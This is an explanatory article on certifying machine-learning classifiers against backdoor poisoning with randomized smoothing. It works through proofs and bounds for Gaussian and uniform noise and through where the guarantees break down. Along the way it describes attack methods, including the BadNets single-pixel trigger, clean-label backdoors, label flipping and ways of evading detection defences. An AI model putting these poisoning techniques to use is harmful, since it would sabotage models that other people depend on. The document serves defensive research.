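# Certified robustness to backdoor poisoning by randomized smoothing, and the limits of two-class bounds

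## Backdoor attacks and what a robustness certificate promises

A backdoor attack sabotages a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds a chosen pattern, the trigger, to some training examples and gives them a chosen label. A model trained on the altered data behaves normally on ordinary inputs but returns the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that builders of large datasets harvest material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, which gives attackers an opportunity. Certified defences aim to prove, for a given prediction, that no alteration below a stated size could have changed it. One family of these defences uses randomized smoothing, which makes a prediction from each of many noisy versions of the data and returns the most common one.

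### A backdoor in handwritten digits

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a small example that is still the reference case. They used a small neural network that classifies MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 99.5% accuracy. Their simplest trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was dark in every original image.

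Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify a 1 as a 5 when the image's corner pixel is lit. They copy some of the 1s in the training set, light the corner pixel in each copy, label the copies 5 and add them to the data. After someone trains the network on this data, the attacker lights the same pixel in a new image of a 1, and the network classifies it as a 5.

Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ordered pairs of digits. The network failed to give marked images the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time, and the pair just described was the worst case. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and for some pairs it fell slightly. Most users would check a new model on clean held-out images, which would not reveal the backdoor. The attack still worked when marked images made up only 10% of the training set. In this scenario the attacker also ran the training and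 in some cases had to adjust its settings. According to Goldblum and colleagues, other researchers showed in the same year that an attacker can succeed by poisoning the data alone, and with far less poisoned data.

One pixel can have this effect because the copies look like 1s but are labelled 5. Only the lit corner distinguishes them from the other 1s, so the network reduces its training error by learning to use it. Gu and colleagues found filters in the network's first layer that had specialised in detecting the trigger. They also trained a traffic-sign detector that misclassified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it.

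*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) defines the attack as follows. Let D be a training set of n examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, and let h(x, D) be the label that a model trained on D gives to a test input x. The attacker replaces r of the examples with (xᵢ + δᵢ, ỹᵢ), where δᵢ is the change to the input and ỹᵢ is the new label. Let D′ be the modified training set, Ω the trigger and ỹ the target label. The attack succeeds on x if h(x + Ω, D′) = ỹ.

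### Related attacks

Other attacks alter some of the same data. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists evasion, clean-label poisoning, backdoor poisoning and clean-label backdoors as separate classes of attack.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data clean and alters only the test input, often by an amount too small for a person to notice. The change is usually tailored to one input and one model. A backdoor trigger is more convenient for the attacker because the same pattern works on almost any input, and on different models trained on the poisoned data.

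Label flipping changes only the training labels. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who flags legitimate emails as spam and spam as harmless until the filter lets a particular message through.

In clean-label poisoning, every training label looks correct to a human. In one version, feature collision, the attacker chooses a test image for the model to misclassify. The attacker then slightly alters training images of another class until a network's internal representations of them are close to that of the chosen image. The trained model tends to misclassify the chosen image, even though that image is unaltered and contains no trigger.

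In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) developed a clean-label backdoor, in which the poisoned images have labels that look correct, because ordinary backdoors are easy to spot on inspection. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images in the standard way and scored all 50,000 with a classifier trained on 1,024 clean examples. About 20 of the roughly 300 images that fitted their labels worst were poisoned, and a person could see that those labels were wrong. Putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class avoids wrong labels but hardly works. Even with 25% of the images poisoned, the attack passed a 50% success rate for only one class, since a network that can recognise a bird by its shape doesn't need to learn the corner pattern as well. Turner and colleagues therefore distorted the images slightly before adding the trigger. A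 person would still agree with the labels, but the images became hard for a network to classify by their content, so it relied on the trigger instead.

| Attack | Training inputs | Training labels | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | untouched | untouched | altered |
| Label flipping | untouched | altered | untouched |
| Clean-label poisoning | slightly altered | look correct | untouched |
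| Standard backdoor | trigger added | changed to the target | trigger added |
| Clean-label backdoor | slightly altered, trigger added | look correct | trigger added |

### Defences that attackers learn to avoid

Most defences against backdoors are empirical, meaning that their designers test them on known attacks and report how often the attacks fail. Neural Cleanse (2019), a well-known example, searches a trained model for a small pattern that pushes every input towards one label, on the theory that such a pattern is probably a trigger. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) cite a later study in which Neural Cleanse missed triggers of other sizes, shapes and positions. They expected a "cat-and-mouse game" in which new attacks break new defences.

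Other defences examine the network's internal representation, where poisoned and clean examples of the same label often form separate clusters. A defender can then delete the suspicious cluster. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) describes an attacker who controls the training and adds an objective that makes the two groups indistinguishable. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022) describes attacks that require only poisoning a few training examples. These attacks leave the correct labels on some images that contain the trigger, which helps blur the boundary between the clusters.

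Published results probably make empirical defences look stronger than they are. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and found that only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs around it. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, both small-image benchmarks. When Abad and colleagues reran a selection on ImageNet-1K, a much harder dataset with 1,000 classes, only Metasift kept the attacks' success rate near zero without severely reducing the model's accuracy on clean inputs.

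Better testing would help, but it can't guarantee robustness, because a test covers only the attacks somebody thought of, and the attacker chooses afterwards. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that when an evasion attack fails, one learns only that this particular attack found nothing.

### A statement about one prediction

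A certificate is a proof that, for a given test input, every alteration smaller than R leaves the prediction unchanged. R is called the certified radius. Because the proof covers every such alteration, an attacker who stays within the radius gains nothing by knowing the defence or inventing a new trigger. The guarantee does not cover larger alterations.

Rosenfeld and colleagues call such a certificate pointwise because it applies to a single prediction. Most earlier guarantees for poisoned data bounded a model's average error over the distribution of test inputs, so a determined attacker could still get one chosen input misclassified. An average bound therefore gives little assurance to an applicant whose loan or parole depends on one prediction.

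The defender can use the certificate without a clean copy of the data. Suppose the certificate computed from a poisoned dataset has radius R, and the attacker changed the data by less than R. Then the clean dataset lies within R of the poisoned one, so it would have led to the same prediction.

A certified prediction may still be wrong. In *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, a plain-language account of the work, Rosenfeld (2020) writes of a certified output that "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". The certificate rules out the attacker as the cause of the error but does not prevent the model's own mistakes. A missing certificate does not show that an attack exists, because these methods can fail to certify a prediction that no attacker could change.

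Researchers evaluate a classifier as a whole by its certified accuracy at a given attack size, which is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. No attack of that size can reduce the classifier's test accuracy below this value. Certified accuracy never rises as the permitted attack size grows.

A robustness certificate depends on how one measures the size of an alteration. Two measures are common, and both treat the alteration as a list of numbers, one for each pixel or other entry. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary geometric length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 norm is the number of entries that changed, regardless of how much. If an attacker changes the pixels of a four-pixel image by 0.6, 0.8, 0 and 0, the ℓ2 norm is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1 and the ℓ0 norm is 2.

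The ℓ2 and ℓ0 norms of the same change can differ greatly. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, turning one black pixel white has an ℓ2 norm of 1 and an ℓ0 norm of 1. Brightening 100 pixels by 0.1 each also has an ℓ2 norm of 1, but an ℓ0 norm of 100. So an ℓ2 limit allows faint changes across a whole image, while an ℓ0 limit allows drastic changes to a few pixels. For labels, the natural choice is the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many were changed, because replacing a 1 with a 5 is no smaller a change than replacing it with a 9.

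### Smoothing the test input

Randomized smoothing began as a defence against evasion. Other researchers first proved guarantees for it with smaller radii than necessary, and Cohen and colleagues then found the exact radius for Gaussian noise.

Take any classifier f and a test input x. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, record the label f gives, and imagine repeating this without end. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that comes up most often:

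g(x) = the label c for which the probability of f(x + ε) = c is largest, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

If an attacker shifts x by an amount that is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of the shifted input are distributed much like those of the original. This limits how much the vote shares can change, so a label with a large enough lead still wins.

The theorem makes this precise. Suppose label A comes up under the noise with probability at least p_A, every other label comes up with probability at most p_B, and p_A is at least as large as p_B. Then g returns A for every input whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

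R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64), or about 0.73. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it makes the inputs harder to recognise, which tends to lower p_A.

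A certificate that uses separate values of p_A and p_B, as here, is a runner-up bound. The simpler two-class bound groups all the other labels together and sets p_B = 1 − p_A. The formula then becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is positive only if A gets more than half the votes. In the example, this R is 0.64.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Fix a shift δ of length ‖δ‖. All that is known about f is that it gives A to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. Cohen and colleagues ask which classifier consistent with that fact would lose the most votes for A when the input moves by δ. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on the best way to tell two distributions apart, the worst case is a classifier that cuts the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier the probability of A after the shift is

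Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Every other classifier with the same p_A gives A at least as large a share of the vote after the shift as the flat-boundary classifier does. With p_A = 0.9 and a shift of length σ, the flat-boundary classifier still gives A about 61% of the vote. That share falls to one half when ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the two-class radius. Nobody can enlarge this radius without knowing more about f, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer just beyond it. Cohen and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for the runner-up bound, provided p_A + p_B ≤ 1.

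In practice, nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of each image through the network and took a lower confidence limit for p_A, accepting a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was too large. When the limit did not exceed one half, the procedure abstained.

On ImageNet, their best smoothed classifier for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 3, the best figures were 12% and 44%. These radii cover only small changes to an image. A radius of 1 allows one pixel to change by 255 brightness levels, the full range, or 1,000 pixels to change by about 8 levels each. Still, smoothing was the first certified defence to work on ImageNet, because its proof does not depend on the network's internal structure.

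### Treating training as part of the function

The theorem assumes only that f takes numbers as input and outputs a label. Early in 2020, three groups saw that it could therefore apply to poisoned data. A test-time label depends on both the training set and the test input, so training on a dataset and then labelling one input can be treated as a single function, called the base learner. Smoothing the base learner means making noisy copies of the training data, training a model on each copy, and having the models vote on the test input's label.

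In the digit example, the network learns from the poisoned copies that a lit corner means 5. Adding strong noise to every training image randomly brightens or darkens that corner in images of all ten digits, which weakens the link between the corner and the label. A trigger that is faint compared with the noise should then have little influence on the vote.

Rosenfeld and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to label-flipping attacks, using noise that flips each training label at random. Estimating the vote among classifiers trained on these noisy labels by sampling would take thousands of training runs. They avoided this by keeping the features of each image fixed and training only a linear classifier on them, for which a formula can bound the vote without sampling. On a version of MNIST restricted to 1s and 7s, Rosenfeld reports a certified accuracy of 75% when an attacker may flip 4%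 of the training labels, while an ordinary network did worse than guessing at that level. The smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for the undefended classifier.

Backdoor attacks are harder to certify against because the attacker changes training inputs as well as labels, and then alters the test input too. Wang and colleagues added random noise to all three and measured the attack in the ℓ0 norm, as the total number of training pixels, labels and test pixels altered. Weber and colleagues added Gaussian or uniform noise to the training inputs and proved a certified radius for the combined size of the triggers in them. Within that radius, a model trained on data with the triggers is guaranteed to make the same prediction on a test input containing the trigger as a model trained on the data without them.

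*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) sets a more demanding goal, a joint certificate. This guarantees that the prediction stays the same under any simultaneous changes to the training set and the test input, as long as each stays within its own set distance of the original. According to the paper, using randomized smoothing to obtain such a certificate is still largely unexplored.

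## The proof that noise in the training data limits a trigger

Suppose a statistician must decide, from a training set with random noise added to every image, whether the original images contained a particular trigger. If the trigger is faint compared with the noise, the statistician will often be wrong. A base learner is trained only on the same noisy images, so the trigger cannot change its votes by more than the best statistical test could detect. The central theorem of Weber and colleagues makes this idea precise.

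### Voting over noisy datasets

As before, h(x, D) is the label that the base learner gives a test input x after training on D. Draw random noise ε₁, …, εₙ, add each εᵢ to the corresponding training input, leave the labels alone and call the resulting dataset D + ε. The vote share of a label y is

q(y | x, D) = the probability that h(x, D + ε) = y,

and the smoothed classifier g(x, D) returns the label with the largest share. The theorem concerns these exact probabilities, which a defender can only estimate by training many models.

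In this procedure, each model trains on a single noisy copy of each image, made before training starts. Many image classifiers instead train with fresh noise on every pass through the data. Doing so here would weaken the guarantee, because a model trained on many noisy copies of the same image could average out the noise and recover the trigger.

Training a neural network usually involves other random choices, such as the starting weights. The proof holds whether the defender fixes these in advance or lets them vary from model to model.

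### Telling two datasets apart

The proof uses the language of hypothesis testing. Let Δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ) list the changes to the training inputs, with δᵢ = 0 for every example the attacker left alone. Someone sees a noisy dataset and must decide between two explanations:

- the null hypothesis, that it is a noisy copy of D
- the alternative hypothesis, that it is a noisy copy of D + Δ.

A type I error is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and a type II error is accepting it when it is false. Either error is easy to avoid alone. A test that always accepts the null hypothesis never makes a type I error, but it makes a type II error on every dataset that came from D + Δ. The quantity that matters is therefore β*(α), the smallest type II error probability of any test whose type I error probability is at most α.

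If the noisy copies of D and D + Δ have the same distribution, no test can do better than guessing, and β*(α) = 1 − α. If the noisy copies never coincide, a perfect test exists and β*(α) = 0. In most cases, β*(α) lies between these two values.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, published in 1933, identifies the best test. Each possible noisy dataset has a likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the alternative hypothesis divided by its probability under the null. The best test rejects the null for the datasets with the highest ratios, taking them in descending order until it reaches the permitted type I error. If always rejecting the null for the next dataset would exceed that limit, the test does so only some of the time.

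A small example makes the lemma easier to follow. Imagine that a noisy dataset can take only four values.

| Noisy dataset | Probability from D | Probability from D + Δ | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
| b | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| c | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| d | 10% | 40% | 4 |

If the type I error may be at most 10%, the best test rejects only d. It then raises a false alarm 10% of the time and detects D + Δ 40% of the time, a higher ratio of detections to false alarms than for any other dataset. It misses D + Δ the other 60% of the time, so β*(0.1) = 0.6. If the limit rises to 30%, the test can also reject c, and β*(0.3) = 0.3.

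### From error rates to votes

Suppose on noisy copies of D, label A gets a vote share of at least p_A and every other label gets at most p_B. The defender wants to know whether A could lose the vote if D became D + Δ. To answer this, the proof treats the base learner as a statistical test.

Train on the noisy dataset, label x, and accept the null hypothesis if the label is A. Otherwise reject it. This test makes a type I error whenever a noisy copy of D leads to some label other than A, which happens with probability at most 1 − p_A. It makes a type II error whenever a noisy copy of D + Δ leads to label A. The type II error probability is therefore exactly A's vote share on the altered data. No test with that type I error can have a type II error below β*(1 − p_A), and so

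q(A | x, D + Δ) ≥ β*(1 − p_A).

Now take any other label B and reject the null hypothesis only when the learner votes for B. The type I error probability is B's original vote share, at most p_B. The type II error probability is the share of noisy copies of D + Δ on which the learner does not vote for B. That share is at least β*(p_B), and so

q(B | x, D + Δ) ≤ 1 − β*(p_B).

Label A still wins if its guaranteed minimum exceeds the maximum for every other label. Rearranged, the condition is

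β*(1 − p_A) + β*(p_B) > 1.

This is Theorem 1 of Weber and colleagues. In the four-dataset example, let p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Both terms equal 0.6, so the sum is 1.2 and the prediction is safe because A keeps at least 60% of the vote. With p_A = 0.7 and p_B = 0.3, the sum is 0.6, which is too low to guarantee the prediction. A learner that votes for A on datasets a and b and for B on c and d has these vote shares, and its vote for A drops from 70% to 30%.

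When the attacker changes nothing, β*(α) = 1 − α, and the condition reduces to p_A > p_B. With two classes and p_B = 1 − p_A, the two terms are equal and the condition becomes β*(1 − p_A) > ½.

The proof assumes nothing about the base learner except its vote shares, so it holds for a nearest-neighbour classifier as well as for a neural network. This generality makes the bound pessimistic, because it must also hold for a learner that detects the trigger as well as possible, and few trained networks are likely to come close to that. Still, Weber and colleagues prove that no better condition can be derived from p_A and p_B alone, provided the two values satisfy a requirement that depends on the number of classes.

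### The radius for Gaussian noise

To get a usable number from the theorem, one has to work out β* for a particular kind of noise, which is easy for Gaussian noise.

Put the pixels of all the training images into one long list. For MNIST, the list has 60,000 × 784 entries, or about 47 million, and a dataset is a single point in a space with that many dimensions. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ surrounds the point D with a round cloud of possible noisy datasets. The attacker's changes move the centre of the cloud by the distance

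S = √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²),

where ‖δᵢ‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the change to image i.

Let z be the position of a noisy dataset relative to D. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio at z is

(z · Δ)/σ² − S²/(2σ²).

The only term that varies from one noisy dataset to another is z · Δ, which measures how far z lies in the direction of the attacker's changes. The best test can therefore use this direction alone, however many others there are. Measured along it in units of σ, noisy copies of D follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and noisy copies of D + Δ follow a normal distribution with mean S/σ and the same standard deviation.

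The problem now involves only two bell curves. The likelihood ratio rises steadily along the line, so the best test rejects the null hypothesis beyond some cutoff. For a type I error of 1 − p_A, the cutoff must leave a share p_A of the first curve below it, which puts it at Φ⁻¹(p_A). The type II error is the share of the second curve below the same cutoff:

β*(1 − p_A) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − S/σ).

For a type I error of p_B, the cutoff is Φ⁻¹(1 − p_B), which equals −Φ⁻¹(p_B) because the curve is symmetric. This gives

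β*(p_B) = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p_B) − S/σ) = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + S/σ).

The two terms add up to more than 1 exactly when

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − S/σ) > Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + S/σ).

Since Φ is an increasing function, the quantities inside the brackets must stand in the same order. Solving for S gives

√(Σ‖δᵢ‖²) < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This formula has the same form as Cohen and colleagues' radius for a single test image, but the distance now covers the changes to the whole training set. It does not include the number of images or pixels, although both can affect the votes.

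Since the defender usually has only the poisoned dataset, Weber and colleagues apply the theorem in reverse. They take p_A and p_B from the votes on the poisoned data and treat the clean data as the poisoned data shifted by −Δ, which has the same length as Δ. The test input, including the trigger, is the same in both cases.

A toy base learner shows how exact and how pessimistic the bound can be. Suppose the training set is 100 numbers, and the learner labels a test number "high" if it exceeds their average and "low" otherwise. The test number is 0.1 above the average, and σ = 0.5. The noise shifts the average with a standard deviation of 0.5/√100 = 0.05, so the test number is two standard deviations above the average and the learner labels it high in 97.7% of noisy datasets. With two classes, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

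An attacker who raises all 100 numbers by 0.1 makes their average equal to the test number. The size of that attack is √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, so the bound is exact. An attacker who can alter only one number would have to raise it by 10 to have the same effect, but the certificate covers such a change only up to 1. The formula gives the same limit in both cases because it must also hold for a learner that has the same vote shares but uses only that one number.

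The Neyman–Pearson argument also gives a larger radius than cruder methods. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a generic bound that works for any two noise distributions and requires only their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much they differ. For two classes with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the generic bound gives a radius of about 0.90, while the exact Neyman–Pearson calculation gives 1.16.

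### One pattern in many training images

Backdoor attackers usually put the same pattern in many images. If r training images receive a pattern δ, the total distance is √(r‖δ‖²) = √r · ‖δ‖, and the condition becomes

‖δ‖ < (σ / (2√r)) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The permitted size of the pattern shrinks in proportion to 1/√r because a pattern repeated across more images is easier to detect. To check whether the attacker had brightened a corner pixel in r noisy images, someone could average that pixel over all of them. Averaging reduces the noise by a factor of √r, which makes a fainter pattern detectable.

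If σ = 0.5 and the vote is nearly unanimous, with p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) ≈ 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) ≈ −2.326. The radius for the whole dataset is therefore 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a full-contrast trigger has a norm of 1 if it covers one pixel and √4 = 2 if it covers four.

| Poisoned images (r) | Permitted norm of the pattern | One pixel at full contrast (norm 1) | Four pixels at full contrast (norm 2) |
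|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | covered | not covered |
| 10 | 0.37 | not covered | not covered |
| 100 | 0.12 | not covered | not covered |

So even these favourable votes certify the prediction against the one-pixel trigger only when it appears in a single training image. With 10 poisoned images, the certificate covers a pixel change of at most 0.37, or about 94 of the 255 brightness levels. With 100, it covers a change of about 30 levels. If the trigger were in 10% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, as in the attack of Gu and colleagues, the certificate would cover a change of less than four levels.

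The proof does not cover the four-pixel trigger, even when the attacker adds it to only one image. If the attacker brightens four pixels equally in that image, the proof holds only up to a change of 0.58 per pixel, where the combined norm reaches the limit of 1.16.

A certificate can cover more poisoned images when the trigger is fainter. Weber and colleagues set the norm of the trigger to 0.1 in their main experiments. At that size, the votes in this example would support a certificate for up to 135 poisoned images. When they put a 4-by-4-pixel trigger with a norm of 4 in 20% of the MNIST training examples, they could certify none of the attacked test images. Wang and colleagues, who counted altered entries instead of using the ℓ2 norm, also concluded that existing smoothing methods based on additive noise have limited effectiveness against backdoors.

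To issue a certificate with this formula, the defender must assume upper limits on the norm of the pattern and on r. The procedure then calculates the radius for that limit on r and abstains if the radius is smaller than the assumed norm. If the attacker poisons more images than the defender assumed, the stated radius for a single pattern is too large. The bound on the total distance S holds for any r, but S alone gives little information about any one image.

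### Noise with a limited range

Theorem 1 also applies to other kinds of noise, and each kind leads to a different way of measuring a trigger. Weber and colleagues work out the case of uniform noise, where the noise on each pixel is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b. The width of this range is w = b − a.

The possible noisy copies of D now fill a box, with each one as likely as any other. The attacker's changes slide the box without altering its shape. If one pixel moves by |δ|, the old and new boxes overlap in a share 1 − |δ|/w of their volume, or not at all if |δ| is w or more. With changes to many pixels, the shares multiply:

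V = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ max(0, 1 − |δᵢⱼ|/w),

where δᵢⱼ is the change to pixel j of image i.

Inside the overlap, D and D + Δ produce each noisy dataset equally often, so the attack does not change the votes that come from there. Only the parts outside the overlap can make a difference, and their probability is 1 − V. Label A can therefore lose at most 1 − V of the vote, and any other label can gain at most 1 − V. A stays ahead if its lead is more than twice that amount, or in other words if

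V > 1 − (p_A − p_B)/2.

Weber and colleagues obtain the same condition from likelihood-ratio tests. Under uniform noise, the likelihood ratio is 1 inside the overlap, 0 where only D could have produced the data, and infinite where only D + Δ could have.

For a fair comparison, both kinds of noise have a standard deviation of 0.5, which requires a range of about 1.73 for the uniform noise. We keep p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, and the attacker can change one pixel in each of r images.

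| Poisoned images (r) | Permitted change, Gaussian noise | Permitted change, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Under uniform noise, the permitted change shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r instead of 1/√r. For small changes, the overlap depends on the sum of the absolute changes, which grows in proportion to the number of poisoned images. Spreading a pattern over several pixels has the same effect. If the attacker brightens four pixels equally in one image, uniform noise permits a change of about 0.27 to each, while Gaussian noise permits 0.58. Weber and colleagues used Gaussian noise in their experiments because it gives the better radius.

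Uniform noise also limits the size of the change that can be certified. If the attacker moves a single pixel of a single image by w or more, the two boxes do not overlap. The noisy data is then enough to tell D from D + Δ, so both values of β* are zero and their sum cannot exceed 1. Weber and colleagues prove this limit for any noise with a bounded range. In their example, noise between 0 and 1 cannot certify any change larger than 1.

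For uniform noise, the practical limit is twice as strict. The lead p_A − p_B cannot exceed 1, so V must be greater than one half, and no pixel may move by more than w/2. Even a unanimous vote does not relax this limit, because all the noisy copies of D might lead to label A while every dataset outside the box containing those copies leads to B, and the vote on D would not reveal this.

Gaussian noise has no such cutoff, because its tails never end, so any two Gaussian distributions overlap at least slightly. The radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1 and p_B approaches 0, but it grows very slowly. For the radius to cover the full-contrast one-pixel trigger in 100 images with σ = 0.5, fewer than one model in 10⁸⁸ could vote for anything but A, which nobody could confirm by sampling.

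The overlap calculation has a close relative in differential privacy, a theory that limits how much the output of a program can reveal about any one person's data. Its central definition compares the probability of an event on two datasets. For any factor k > 0, let η(k) be the smallest number such that, for every event,

probability on D ≤ k × (probability on D + Δ) + η(k).

If the event is a vote for A, then A's share on the altered data is at least (p_A − η(k))/k. If the event is a vote for anything except B, then the share of votes not for B is at least (1 − p_B − η(k))/k. The defender can choose the best k for each limit. If the two limits add to more than 1, A still wins. For uniform noise the best choice is k = 1, where η(1) = 1 − V. This gives the same condition as the overlapping boxes.

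*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses this version of the argument, which is equivalent to the one based on β* but easier to apply when randomness enters at several stages. Privacy researchers have worked out η(k) for many randomised training procedures, and numerical methods can combine the values for different stages. Calculating β* directly for such a combination is often impractical.

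### Choosing the amount of noise

As with noise on a test image, a larger σ increases the radius only if the votes remain decisive enough. Here they tend to become less decisive because the models learn less about the classes from noisier training images.

In the example with p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, suppose the defender doubles the noise level σ from 0.5 to 1 and all the votes that A loses go to B. The radius increases if A keeps more than about 88% of the vote and shrinks if A keeps less.

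For the toy learner that compares a number with an average, the two effects cancel. Doubling σ to 1 leaves the test number one standard deviation above the average. Its vote falls from 97.7% to 84.1%, and the radius is still 1 × 1 = 1. More noise cannot increase the radius because it already equals the size of the smallest attack that works. A neural network may respond to a faint pattern far more sharply than an average does, in which case noise can make the smoothed prediction more stable than the original one.

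Weber and colleagues found that heavier noise reduced certified accuracy at small radii and increased it at large ones. The crossover is clear in their results for networks trained on ImageNet images with an algorithm that limits the influence of each training example. They put a one-pixel trigger with a norm of 1 in 10% of the training data.

| Noise (σ) | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy at radius 0.05 | at radius 0.2 | at radius 0.5 |
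|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75.4% | 52.5% | 41.6% | 19.7% |
| 1.0 | 63.5% | 37.3% | 30.1% | 21.0% |

The heavier noise lowered accuracy on clean images by about 12 percentage points and certified accuracy at the smallest radius by about 15. At a radius of 0.5, it raised certified accuracy by little more than one point. A defender therefore has to decide which attacks to prepare for before choosing σ, because preparing for large triggers means giving up some protection against small ones.

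Part of the loss comes from a mismatch between training and testing, because the models learn from noisy images but then have to label a test image without noise. Adding fresh random noise to the test image would reduce the mismatch, but according to Weber and colleagues it would also weaken the bound. They instead seed the test noise with a hash of the trained model, a short code that depends on every parameter in the model file. The same model always adds the same noise, so this step counts as part of the base learner. Since the theorem holds for any base learner, the proof needs no change, and the votes become more decisive at the same σ.

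## Which changes the guarantee covers: trigger, labels and test input

A standard backdoor attack alters training images, their labels and the test image. The Gaussian radius of Weber and colleagues covers only the changes to the training images. To cover all three, a defender needs a joint certificate, which requires either adding noise in more places or checking each trained model separately.

### The same marked image, with and without patterns in the training data

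When the total size of the patterns Δ is below the radius, the theorem guarantees that

g(x + Ω, D + Δ) = g(x + Ω, D).

The test input, including the trigger Ω, and the labels are the same on both sides, because adding Δ to a dataset changes only its training inputs. D is therefore the poisoned dataset with the patterns removed and the attacker's labels left in place, not the dataset that existed before the attack.

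In the digit example, D still contains the copied 1s labeled 5, but with dark corners. A certificate means that lighting the corners did not change the prediction.

Within the radius, that rules out the usual backdoor, in which the smoothed classifier changes its answer because it learned to connect the pattern with a label. This holds whichever images the attacker marked, and even if each one received a different pattern. For a clean-label backdoor, the guarantee covers everything the attacker did to the training data. The labels never changed, so D is the original dataset, and each δᵢ can include both the trigger and the slight distortion of the image.

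If the attacker also changed labels, the attack may succeed through those labels alone. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit. If marked copies of 1s made up 10% of the enlarged training set, it would contain about as many 1s labelled 5 as 1s labelled 1. A model trained on the same images with the corner patterns removed might well classify any 1 as a 5. The marked test image would then get the label 5 with or without the patterns, and the prediction could be both certified and wrong. Rosenfeld's remark that a wrong certified output would have been wrong anyway holds here only for a dataset that already contains the attacker's labels.

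Weber and colleagues write that their system can still be vulnerable to label flipping, and they expect that covering both attacks in one framework will require nontrivial extensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues certify against label flips alone. On Dogfish, a two-class task of telling dogs from fish, their classifier kept a certified accuracy of 81.3% against an attacker who could push an undefended classifier's accuracy below 1%.

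The guarantee also does not cover the direct effect of Ω on the test image, which is why the formula sets no limit on the size of Ω. If the attacker finds a pattern that makes even models trained on clean data read a 1 as a 5, both sides of the equation are 5, so the certificate is valid and the attack still works. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* accordingly lists the method of Weber and colleagues among those that do not capture joint changes to training and test data.

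Both gaps arise because the proof bounds an attack's effect by how well a statistical test could detect the attack under the noise. Weber and colleagues add no noise to the labels, so a single changed label would let the test tell the two datasets apart with certainty. β* would then be zero and the certificate would fail. Any change to the test image would have the same effect. The hash-seeded test noise does not prevent this, because it counts as part of the base learner.

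A single certificate must cover the changes to the patterns, the labels and the test image together, because separate certificates cannot be combined. A certificate for the patterns shows that removing them leaves the prediction unchanged. A certificate for the labels would then have to start from the votes on the dataset without patterns, and the defender does not have that dataset.

### Gaussian noise on the test image too

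The general theorem of Weber and colleagues allows noise on the test input and lets the test input and training data shift together. Their Gaussian corollary does not use this option, because it compares two datasets for one fixed test input. Using this option gives a joint certificate for images with little extra work.

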